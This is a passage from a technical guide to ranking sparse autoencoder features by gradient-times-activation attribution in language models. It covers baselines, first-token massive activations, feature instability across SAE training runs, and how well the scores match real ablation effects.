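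Templeton and colleagues also tried "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", comparing "sad" with "happy". The two features with the highest scores responded to a wish to be alone and to sadness. Leaving out several features that fire on the first token, the three most active features were, in order, the one for a wish to be alone, one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone". The researchers call the Kobe Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the top-scoring features mostly reflected the input words or the output and revealed no intermediate steps.

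Shu and colleagues made a broader comparison on reading-comprehension questions. About 103 features were active per example, and only 18 percent of the top half by average activation were also in the top half by average score. When they asked a different question about the same passage, about 90 percent of the most active features stayed the same, compared with about 50 percent of the highest-scoring ones. This makes sense, since most of the text is identical but the answer differs.

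Rankings by score and by gradient can also differ widely. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports both for sparse features in an image model. The feature with the second-highest score ranked 146th by sensitivity, which measures how well a feature's direction aligns with the gradient. Its sensitivity was 0.004, a quarter of the top feature's, but its average activation was 239. Selecting by gradient alone would probably have missed it. The top-scoring feature ranked third by sensitivity.

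### Signs

Papers differ in the sign they give to features that helped. Marks and colleagues subtract the original value from the ablated one, so helpful features get negative scores. Dupre la Tour and Mossing score features by their effect on a loss, which is lower when the model gives a completion a higher probability, so they put a minus sign in front of the product to make helpful features positive.

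Nanda uses an original prompt and an altered one. The score is the gradient on the altered prompt multiplied by the difference in activation between the two prompts (original minus altered). It estimates how much of the right answer would return if a researcher copied the original activation into the altered run. Taking the gradient on the original prompt instead estimates how much of the right answer would be lost by copying the altered activation into the original run. Both scores use the same activations, but they generally differ because their gradients come from different runs.

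Large negative scores often deserve attention. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting one feature to zero at every position except the first raised the probability to 0.403, so this feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The gradient predicted the change closely, but they chose this example after seeing their results.

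Marks and colleagues and Elimadi select features by the absolute value of the score, which keeps features like this one. Shu and colleagues keep only features with positive scores, which drops them. Absolute values are better for listing everything that influenced the output, and signed values for listing what promoted the predicted token. Signs are easy to get wrong, so it helps to ablate the top feature once and check that the metric moves in the expected direction.

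### Combining positions, prompts and layers

A 100-token prompt with 32 active features per token produces 3,200 scores for one SAE. Marks and colleagues combine scores across prompts in one of two ways. If the prompts share a template, they average each feature's score over the prompts separately at each token position. Otherwise, they sum each feature's scores over all positions in a prompt, then average the sums over the prompts.

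Summing a feature's scores over positions estimates the effect of removing the feature from the whole prompt at once, because first-order effects at the same layer add up. But positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel. Guo and colleagues define zero ablation to match the sum, applying the edit at every position after the first.

Shu and colleagues average over tokens instead, as do Dupre la Tour and Mossing. Within one prompt, this ranks features in the same order as the sum, but across prompts it gives short prompts more weight. A feature that contributes 2 in total has an average of 0.2 on a 10-token prompt and 0.02 on a 100-token prompt.

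Elimadi adds up scores only at positions that matter for the task. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, these are the last token and the three places where a name appears. Elimadi then averages the scores over prompts before taking absolute values. The order matters because a feature that scores +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half has an average score of zero but an average absolute score of 2.

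Scores can be averaged over prompts because a sparse feature keeps the same meaning from one text to the next, whereas the same pixel in an image classifier's input may show a dog in one picture and grass in another. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that averaging over tokens and prompts reduces the noise from any particular choice of text.

Scores from different layers should not be added together. Suppose a feature in layer 3 affects the output only by activating a feature in layer 8, which contributes 2 to the logit difference. Both features can score about 2, because removing either one removes the same contribution. Nanda explains that attributions add up across parts of the same layer but not across layers.

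The number of features worth listing depends on how widely the effect is spread among them. In a version of GPT-2 small that Elimadi trained further on ordinary text, 1,612 features were active at the chosen positions in the name task. The 48 features with the largest absolute scores accounted for half of the total absolute score, so a top-ten list would have left out most of it. It took 343 features to account for 90 percent.

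### Cost

With a baseline of zero or a stored average, each prompt needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline adds a second forward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to three or four forward passes, compared with 38,400 for ablating every active feature in the earlier GPT-2 example. A ranking at a single layer doesn't need the backward pass to continue through the earlier layers.

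With very large dictionaries, the SAE can account for a substantial part of the computation. Encoding one activation vector with 4,000 entries into two million features takes about 8 billion multiplications, roughly as many as a model with 8 billion parameters needs to process one token. The dot products with g add little, because with a baseline of zero only active features need them. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues averaged fewer than 300 active features per token.

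### Skipping the encoder

Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out the encoder. In place of fᵢ they use x · vᵢ, the projection of the activation vector onto the decoder direction, and their baseline is the same projection of x̄, an average activation vector. For a metric that should be high, such as a log-probability, the score is

sᵢ = ((x − x̄) · vᵢ)(g · vᵢ)

If vᵢ has length 1, this estimates the effect of resetting the vector's whole component along vᵢ to its average. That component can include contributions from other features whose directions overlap with vᵢ and from the error term.

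In the worked example, if we ignore b and ε and use a baseline of zero, the activation vector is (3, 2, 10). Its projection onto D's direction is 3 × 0.93 − 2 × 0.37 = 2.05, so D scores 2.05 × 0.539, or about 1.1. D now ranks second, behind A, although its encoder activation is zero. Its score comes from the overlap between its direction and those of A and B. The scores of A, B and C are unchanged, so the four scores add up to 2.3, while g · x is 1.2. The sum identity no longer holds because the method counts part of the vector twice.

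Whether this is a drawback depends on the purpose. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the variant to compare good and bad completions of the same prompt and find directions they can steer. Steering along a direction has the same effect on the model whether or not the encoder marks the feature as active, and the projection can pick up a weak signal that the encoder's threshold would remove. The version with the encoder is safer for explaining which features were responsible for an output, since an inactive feature can't score highly there just because it resembles an active one. Encoding x as well takes little compute for most dictionaries and lets you flag any high-scoring feature whose activation is zero.

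## What to do about the first token

The procedure in the previous section excludes the first token before sorting. Otherwise, a few features at that position can rank highest on almost any prompt.

### Why the first position is unusual

At the first position of GPT-2 small, one of the 768 numbers in the residual stream reaches about 3,000, roughly a hundred times the values at later positions. Researchers call such outliers massive activations, and Llama and Gemma models have them too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reviews evidence that early feed-forward layers write these values, that they can be mostly independent of the text, and that they draw attention to the tokens that carry them.

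A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. In trained models, much of that head's attention goes to the first token, which often receives more than half of the attention from later positions. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The vectors that heads copy from it are small, so a head that attends mostly to it adds little to the residual stream. When one independent researcher slightly raised the massive activation in GPT-2 small, just after the rescaling step that precedes attention, 99.9 percent of heads and positions from layer 4 onwards attended more to the first token.

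Sparse autoencoders add a second problem, because many of the public ones were trained without this position. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs for every layer of Google's two smaller Gemma 2 models and collected no activations from BOS tokens, end-of-sequence tokens or padding. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, put a begin-of-text token in front of every document when they ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, then dropped that token's activations before training. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead rescale every activation vector to length 1 before encoding it. They believe one of the main effects is to give first-token positions less importance in training.

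An SAE can fail badly on tokens left out of its training data. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 after discarding every activation vector more than ten times as long as the median. These SAEs reconstructed ordinary tokens as well as standard SAEs did. Over all tokens, however, their squared error was 3.5 times the variance of the activations, so always guessing the average vector would have been more accurate. The feature activations that Gemma Scope or Llama Scope gives for a BOS token are also extrapolations, and a feature's label, which comes from ordinary text, may not describe what the feature responds to there.

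### How a huge activation distorts the scores

Suppose feature A has an activation of 400 at the first position and a slope of 0.01, and feature B has an activation of 6 on a later word and a slope of 0.3. With a baseline of zero, A scores 4.0 and B scores 1.8, so A ranks first. Each score is calculated as if the slope stayed constant while the activation fell to zero, a drop of 400 for A but only 6 for B. If A's slope dropped to zero once its activation had fallen by 50, removing A would lower the metric by only 0.5, and B should have ranked first.

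The slope is likely to change over a step that large, because each attention and feed-forward block rescales the vector to a roughly fixed length before using it. The block therefore responds to the vector's proportions and hardly at all to its size. Suppose a first-position vector has length 400 along one dominant direction and 40 across all the others combined, and the metric is simply the dominant part after rescaling, 400/√(400² + 40²) = 0.995. The slope with respect to the dominant part is only about 0.000025, so its attribution score is 400 × 0.000025 = 0.01. Removing the dominant part would lower the metric by 0.995, about a hundred times as much. Other features at the same position can score much too high, as an example below shows.

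Dictionaries that rescale their input, such as OpenAI's for GPT-2, make the problem less visible. Their activations at the first position look ordinary because the vector has length 1 when it reaches the encoder. Removing the feature from the real residual stream, however, moves the vector by n × fᵢvᵢ, where n is the length before rescaling. The correct score is therefore

sᵢ = n × fᵢ × (g · vᵢ)

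and n is very large at the first position. Leaving n out makes the first token look harmless, but it also misstates the scores at every other position, since n varies from token to token.

### Baselines that cancel the first token

Attention heads read only the current and earlier positions, so the first position's vector at every layer depends only on the first token and the model's weights. If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, then at any given layer the first position's vector, feature activations, and SAE error term are the same in every prompt.

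The consequence for the score (f − r) × slope depends on the baseline r:

- With a contrasting prompt, r is the feature's activation on that prompt's BOS token, which equals f. The score is exactly zero, whatever the slope.
- With a position-specific mean, r is an average of identical numbers, so it also equals f and the score is again zero.
- With a baseline of zero, the score is f × slope. The slope depends on the later tokens, so the score varies from prompt to prompt even though the feature's activation never changes.
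- With a dataset mean, r is far too small to help. A feature that fires at 400 on the first token of every 1,024-token document and nowhere else has a mean of 0.39. In the example above, A's score falls only from 4.0 to 3.996.

The same argument applies to any opening that two prompts share, so all scores are zero until the first token that differs. If we compare "The teacher" with "The teachers", the word "The" scores zero even without a BOS token. The cancellation requires an encoder that processes each token separately. BatchTopK SAEs choose the strongest activations across a batch of tokens during training, so they meet this requirement only if they use a fixed threshold after training, as Delisle and Tan do.

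A score of zero here means the first token cannot explain the difference between the two prompts, though it may still affect both predictions. Suppose an attention head attends to the BOS token in one prompt and to an earlier name in the other. The vector at the later position, which the head attends from, determines where the head attends, so features at that position receive the attribution for the change.

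### Models whose first token is ordinary text

GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5 add no BOS token by default, so the first token is whatever word the text starts with. The first-position vector then varies with that word, and subtracting a position-specific mean no longer gives exactly zero. Subtracting the mean still removes most of the distortion if the large values barely depend on the word. For example, a feature that ranges from 396 to 404 across first words, with a mean of 400, is at most 4 from its mean, which is no larger than an ordinary feature's step.

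Delisle and Tan tested how much the large component varies. They found the first principal component, the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, and replaced each vector's component along it with an average. They then measured the loss, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next token.

| Model | Unedited | Average over all positions | Average at the same position |
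|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

GPT-2 does almost as well with the position average, even though its texts start with different words. Llama starts every text with the same token, and its loss is unchanged to three decimal places. For Qwen, the position average still raises the loss a lot, which suggests that the large values also occur at positions that differ from text to text.

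Another solution for models like GPT-2 is to put a fixed token in front of the prompt. The first real word then moves to the second position, where activations are much closer to normal, and the fixed token's scores cancel exactly under the two baselines above. In one set of experiments on several models, even a randomly chosen token had much of this effect. The added token changes the input slightly, so it is worth checking that the model still makes the prediction you want to explain.

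### Top-ranked features that do not recur

The strongest evidence that massive activations distort rankings comes from Delisle and Tan, who tested whether retraining an SAE gives the same top features. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token on a middle layer of each of ten models, usually with five random seeds per model. They ranked the features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

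In the five most affected models, the most important features recurred across runs less often than features picked at random. Depending on the model, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. One would expect the reverse, because the model's behaviour should constrain important features more tightly than unimportant ones.

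They repeated the ranking with gradients, multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it and summing the absolute values over all tokens. The table gives the percentage of features that recurred. The last column is for SAEs trained on activations with the first principal component removed.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 by ablation | Top 50 by gradient × activation | Top 50 by gradient × activation, component removed |
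|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 53.5 | 64.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 74.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 89.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 45.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 16.0 | 46.5 |

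In the two Gemma models, the top features ranked by ablation recurred more often than the rest of the dictionary, so an ablation study would not have revealed the problem with ranking by attribution. When features were ranked by gradient times activation, only 16 percent of the top 50 recurred in the larger model. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the baseline and the actual activation, raised this to only 31 percent and left GPT-2 at 7 percent.

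### Why the top features change from run to run

The first principal component accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of these models, so an SAE has to reconstruct it accurately to keep its error low. Many combinations of features can do this. Suppose the vector is 400 units long in the direction v. One feature pointing along v can reproduce it with an activation of 400. So can two features that point along 0.2v + 0.98u and 0.2v − 0.98u, where u is any direction at right angles to v. If each has an activation of 1,000, their contributions along v add up to 400 and their contributions along u cancel. TopK training doesn't penalize large activations, so it doesn't favor the single feature. Each run learns its own set of partly aligned features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. They found 38 to 106 tiles in each model, about 1 percent of the features in use, and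 almost none recurred.

Tiles can get very large attribution scores. If the metric's slope is 0 along v and 0.01 along u, the two features in the example score 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 9.8 and −9.8. Both would rank near the top by absolute value, although together they contribute nothing.

Ablation gives tiles large effects too, because removing one of them leaves the other's 980 units along u uncancelled. If the metric is 4 times the component along u after rescaling, which gives the slope of 0.01 at the starting point, removing the first tile lowers the metric by about 3.9. Its score of 9.8 is two and a half times too high, but its effect is still large. Delisle and Tan confirmed that the broken cancellation causes most of the damage. In four affected models, removing only the part of each top feature at right angles to the principal component reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the harm from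 removing the whole feature. These effects are real, but they reflect how one particular SAE splits up a vector.

Training details support this explanation. Adding a penalty on the size of the activations to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error hardly changed. ReLU SAEs, which already have such a penalty, scored 95 percent or higher on every model tested. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all showed the problem.

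The exact percentages probably don't apply to public dictionaries. The SAEs in the study were small, with four features per residual stream dimension, and were trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, including tokens at the first position. The rankings also measured importance for the average loss on that text, whereas an attribution ranking usually explains one token. The mechanism should still apply to any SAE trained on massive activations without a penalty on activation size.

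### Two fixes for the dominant direction

The first fix, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, requires training a new SAE. They compute the first principal component, subtract each vector's component along it, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back when they insert the reconstruction into the model. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features by ablation that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Reconstruction of the rest of the vector also improved, by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent elsewhere, because the SAE no longer used active features to represent the dominant direction.

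The second fix keeps the existing SAE but drops from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the first principal component is 0.01 or more. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a random direction averages 0.00024, so the cutoff is about 40 times the chance average. The fix removed between 0.7 and 3.9 percent of the features in use, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 recurred. However, the list loses the features with the largest measured effects. In GPT-2, the average effect of removing one top-50 feature fell from 0.0966 to 0.0130.

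They also tested whether the corrected lists were more useful. From each top 50, they chose five features and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", and if copying from a sentence that differed only in another noun did not change that preference. With the original lists, no edits succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After the second fix, the success rates were 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent, respectively. The rate for Gemma-2-2B, whose ablation ranking was already sound, stayed at 64 to 65 percent. The corrected lists are clearly better in the affected models, though most edits still failed.

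### When removing the first position is not enough

Dropping the first position from the ranking is simpler than either fix and works well in GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan left that position out of the loss used for ranking, without retraining anything, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 5.5 to 70 percent. When they left it out of the SAE's training data but ranked over all positions, the share was only 40 percent, so the first position still needs to be left out of the ranking even when the SAE was not trained on it.

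Whether it works elsewhere depends on where the massive activations are. An appendix to the paper measures the first principal component's share of the variance, recomputed after leaving out different tokens:

| Model and input | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
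| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS token | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with its usual BOS token, one position causes nearly all of the dominance, and excluding it solves the problem. Excluding one position changes little in Qwen, Pythia, or Llama without its BOS token, so forgetting to add the token to Llama's input can make the problem harder to fix.

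Vector length can help find the other positions. For public SAEs on Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan tried discarding tokens whose vectors were more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. At the early and middle layers they tested, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8 percent of tokens, and the dominant component's share fell from over 99 percent to under 3 percent. A length cutoff does not fully solve the problem in Qwen-2.5-7B, because even on ordinary tokens about 27 of the 64 active features pointed partly along the dominant direction, compared with about 3 in GPT-2. For Qwen-2.5-7B, dropping those features is safer than dropping positions.

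Whether the first token needs special treatment also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, the dominant component accounts for 10 percent of the variance after the first layer, 93 percent after the fourth and 45 percent after the eleventh. A ranking at a very early layer may not need any.

### Which treatment to use

With a contrasting prompt as the baseline and a shared BOS token, the first token's scores are already zero and need no correction. A position-specific mean also makes them zero for prompts that share a template. Results from Delisle and Tan suggest that a position-matched baseline helps more generally. When they replaced each active feature's value with a value it takes at similar positions in other texts, 87 percent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, compared with 4 percent when they used the feature's overall mean. With position-matched values, the figure was 97.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B,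 but only 52 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 42.5 percent for Pythia-1.4B.

Most rankings for a single prompt use a baseline of zero. With that baseline, the simplest treatment is to exclude the first position from the ranking and report its total on a separate line. This keeps the features that respond to the text at the top of the list and still shows how much of the score came from the first token. The total should sum absolute values, because large positive and negative scores can cancel, as the two tiles do. That line should also include the first position's error term, especially with Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, which may reconstruct that position poorly.

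Excluding the first position limits the list to what the later tokens contributed. The first token also affects predictions, as the damage to Llama's loss in the earlier test shows. In a model without a BOS token, the first position may hold a word that matters. If GPT-2 is given the prompt "Paris is the capital of", excluding that position removes the only mention of Paris, and with it any feature that recognizes the city there. Features on later words may still carry the information, because attention copies it forward. Putting a fixed token in front of the prompt avoids excluding one of its words.

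For Pythia and Qwen, rankings should exclude both the first position and the features aligned with the dominant direction. Computing that direction requires a sample of activation vectors from the layer, and Delisle and Tan used 50,000. The sample has to include the tokens with massive activations, or the calculation will find a different direction. Retraining with bypass makes sense mainly for someone already planning to train a dictionary.

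### Padding and chat templates

Software that processes several prompts at once adds padding tokens to make them the same length. Padding after the text doesn't affect attribution at the real tokens, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, and the padding's own gradients are zero. The metric must come from the last real token, which may not be the last entry in the array. Padding before the text is also harmless if the attention mask, which makes the model ignore padding, is on. But the first real token is then no longer at index zero, so code that drops index zero removes a padding token and leaves the BOS token in the ranking. This would explain the odd figures for Gemma-2-2B in the table above, where leaving out the first array position had little effect (none in 512-token windows) but leaving out special tokens had a large effect. Code should use the attention mask to find the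 first real token, and should exclude padding from any average used as a baseline.

Chat models wrap each message in a template of special tokens that mark whose turn it is. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, they left out all the tokens that introduce the user's message. Those tokens have much longer vectors than the others and are the same in every document, so the treatment for a BOS token applies to the whole fixed opening, including the system prompt if every conversation has the same one. With a contrasting prompt, the whole opening scores zero because it is identical in both prompts.

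The template tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's need different treatment, because their activations depend on everything the user wrote. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last of these tokens, so excluding them could remove the most important features in the ranking. Lieberum and colleagues kept the opening of the model's turn in their training data. Because messages differ in length, a position-specific mean for these tokens requires counting positions from the end of the prompt.

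### Checking whether a ranking is affected

This check needs no extra backward passes for the original prompt:

1. Measure the length of the activation vector at every position, and mark the first real token and any position more than ten times as long as the median.
2. Add up the absolute scores at the marked positions, and divide by the total over all positions. In a 100-token prompt, an average position accounts for 1 percent, so a share of 30 percent at one position is a warning.
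3. Sort the features with and without the marked positions, and count how many of the top ten appear in both lists.
4. Repeat the ranking on an unrelated prompt. A feature near the top of both lists probably reflects the first token or the dominant direction.

If the two lists in step 3 agree and step 4 finds nothing in common, the first token has not distorted the ranking. If the lists differ, the one without the marked positions is the one to use. If they agree but the same features also lead on unrelated prompts, as could happen with Qwen-2.5-7B, the fix is to compare those features' decoder directions with the first principal component and drop the ones above the 0.01 cutoff. With a second SAE for the same layer, trained from a different random seed, you can also check whether each top feature has a close match in the other dictionary. A feature without one may be a tile.

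## How closely the scores match real ablation

To check an attribution score, a researcher ablates the feature, measures the change in the metric and compares that change with the score. Researchers can measure the agreement in several ways, and the same scores can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Measures of agreement

Sign agreement is the share of features whose score and ablation effect have the same sign. It depends on how a researcher treats zero and near-zero values, because a score of exactly zero has no sign, and many active features have effects so small that their sign is mostly rounding error.

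Rank correlation, usually Spearman's coefficient, compares the ranking of features by score with their ranking by ablation effect. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores and effects follow a straight line, so a few features with large effects can dominate it.

Top-k overlap is the number of features that rank in the top k by both score and effect. Two random lists of ten drawn from 1,000 share 0.1 features on average, so even an overlap of three is far above chance.

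Mean absolute error is the average distance between score and effect, in the units of the metric.

Suppose five features have the effects below, and two methods estimate them.

| Feature | Real effect | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Q | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| T | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sign agreement | | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
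| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Overlap of top two | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Method 1 estimates every effect at half its true size, so it has the larger average error but ranks the features in the correct order. Method 2 has a smaller average error but ranks the wrong feature second.

The most useful measure for a ranking is top-k overlap, with k set to the number of features someone will examine, along with whether the signs of those features match those from ablation. Rank correlation over all active features can be low only because the order of hundreds of near-zero effects is noise. Mean absolute error matters when someone uses the size of the scores, for instance to apply a cutoff or compare features in different layers.

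### Comparisons from 2024

In an early test on sparse features, Marks and colleagues compared the estimated and real effects of each feature and error term at each token position. They used Pythia-70M and 30 inputs from one grammar task, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb ("The athlete that the managers like"). The estimates were generally good, and the inaccurate ones tended to be too small. The clearest failures were in the first layer's MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers.

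Errors confined to certain layers matter most when features from different layers are ranked together, because an early feature then ranks below a later one with the same real effect. Marks and colleagues switched to integrated gradients for their own experiments because its scores were much closer to the real effects in those layers.

Templeton and colleagues tested a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, on the earlier prompts about John wanting to be alone and about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played. They ablated every active feature at every token position, using a separate forward pass for each ablation. The correlation with the ablation effects was about 0.81 for attribution scores and 0.12 for activations. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest scores were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten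 most active features. The same five features ranked highest by score and by ablation effect, though in a different order.

They also changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, and the model completed the prompt with "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest ablation effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had small ones, so the effects depended on the question. Two prompts are a small sample. If 0.81 is a linear correlation, it also leaves about a third of the variance in the effects unexplained.

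### Why the size of an edit predicts so little

When all decoder directions have length 1, sorting features by activation sorts them by how far removing each one would move the activation vector. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) tested whether that distance predicts the effect on the output. They added random vectors of various sizes to GPT-2's activations and recorded how much the loss changed.

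The size of the added vector correlated only weakly with the change in loss. Two vectors of the same size could differ in effect by up to a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction. The gradient multiplied by the added vector predicted the change much better, even for vectors of moderate size. Its predictions were most accurate in later layers and for smaller vectors.

This is indirect evidence about ablation, because random vectors are not features. Olmo and colleagues also found that, from layer 3 onwards, the loss slopes more steeply along the difference between two real activation vectors than along a random direction. They warn that a model may be insensitive to small changes around an activation, in which case the gradient there would be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

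### Single ablations in four models

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues published a much broader test on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one public SAE on the residual stream near the middle of each model. Their 8,828 prompts covered eleven tasks, including naming capitals, languages, birthplaces and occupations, giving antonyms, completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, and two-digit arithmetic. They chose features on 7,063 of the prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

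The gradient was compared with a linear probe, a regression line fitted across prompts with the same task, answer and length. The line relates the answer's log-probability to the projection of the last token's activation vector onto a feature's decoder direction. Multiplying the line's slope by the change ablation makes to that projection predicts the effect on the log-probability, using only activations and outputs.

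They then set one feature at a time to zero at every position except the first, leaving the SAE error term in place. The ablations covered seven to nine of the tasks, depending on the model. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the correct answer's log-probability within each task.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-feature pairs | 1,795 | 10,727 | 29,180 | 1,782 |
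| Sign agreement, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Sign agreement, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Mean absolute error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation within tasks, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation within tasks, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign agreement is below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a disagreement. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there. Its low figures therefore show that it often predicts zero, not that it usually gets the sign wrong. The other two measures don't have this rule, and the gradient does much better on both.

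Sign agreement is about as high in the two Gemma models as in GPT-2, but the correlation between predicted and real effects is about 0.6 in Gemma, compared with 0.94 in GPT-2. In Gemma, the scores usually show whether a feature helped or hurt, but they are a much less reliable measure of how much.

The researchers selected the features in this test with a statistical procedure that uses only activations and outputs. This makes the accuracy figures fairer in one way, because the researchers did not pick features whose scores looked good. It also means the figures don't directly describe the top ten features in an attribution ranking.

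### Averaging over prompts

Guo and colleagues also replaced each prompt's gradient with the average gradient over the other prompts in its group. The mean absolute error rose in every model, from 0.026 to 0.054 in GPT-2 and from 0.009 to 0.032 in Llama, with smaller increases in the Gemma models.

Multiplying a feature's average activation by its average slope can give a score with the wrong sign, because activation and slope can vary together. Suppose a feature fires on one prompt in ten, with an activation of 10 and a slope of 0.5. On the other nine prompts it is off, and its slope is −0.1. The average of activation times slope is 0.5. The average activation is 1 and the average slope is −0.04, so the product of the averages is −0.04.

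The covariance of activation and slope contributed more to the effect than the product of their averages for 52 percent of the feature-task pairs in GPT-2, 34 and 39 percent in the Gemma models, and 17 percent in Llama. A ranking over many prompts should therefore compute each prompt's score first and then average the scores.

### The Turkish example

The prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", on which a Gemma-2-9B feature had a large negative score, also shows how activation-based selection can mislead. Guo and colleagues used FDFI, a feature-importance statistic computed from activations and outputs, to select 39 features for naming a country's language. FDFI ranked feature 102779 first and feature 99439 23rd, and the researchers ablated each one on three prompts.

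| Prompt and answer | Feature | Size of edit | Predicted change | Real change | Probability of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In Turkey, people commonly speak" (Turkish) | 102779 | 97.0 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.349 → 0.353 |
| | 99439 | 24.2 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.349 → 0.403 |
| "Most people in Lebanon speak" (Arabic) | 102779 | 18.6 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.448 → 0.448 |
| | 99439 | 15.3 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.448 → 0.462 |
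| "Italy's most widely spoken language is" (Italian) | 102779 | 64.4 | 0.0007 | −0.0002 | 0.622 → 0.621 |
| | 99439 | 17.9 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.622 → 0.629 |

Each change is the effect of removing the feature, so a positive number means that the feature had been suppressing the answer. On the first prompt, removing 102779 moved the activation vector four times as far as removing 99439 but had less than a tenth of the effect. One backward pass predicted both results closely. The predicted sign is wrong only for 102779 on the Italian prompt, where the effect is too small to matter.

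The predictions were much worse for groups of features. On the Italian prompt, the researchers also separately removed two sets of ten features, one chosen by the importance statistic and the other by attribution. The summed predictions were 0.176 and 0.316 respectively, but the real changes were −0.142 and −0.066, so accurate scores for single features don't guarantee an accurate total. The example is also favourable to attribution, because the selection rule required the attribution set to have the larger effect.

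### What activation statistics cannot determine

Guo and colleagues argue that, in general, no statistic computed from activations and outputs alone can find features like 99439.

The argument is easiest to see in a layer with only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are equal on every prompt. The output is x₁ in one model and x₂ in another. Both models produce the same activations and outputs on every prompt, so every correlation, regression or significance test gives the same result for both. But raising x₁ by 1 while leaving x₂ alone raises the output by 1 in the first model and doesn't change it in the second. A third model, with the output 5x₁ − 4x₂, also fits the data, and there the effect is 5. The data are compatible with any effect, including a negative one.

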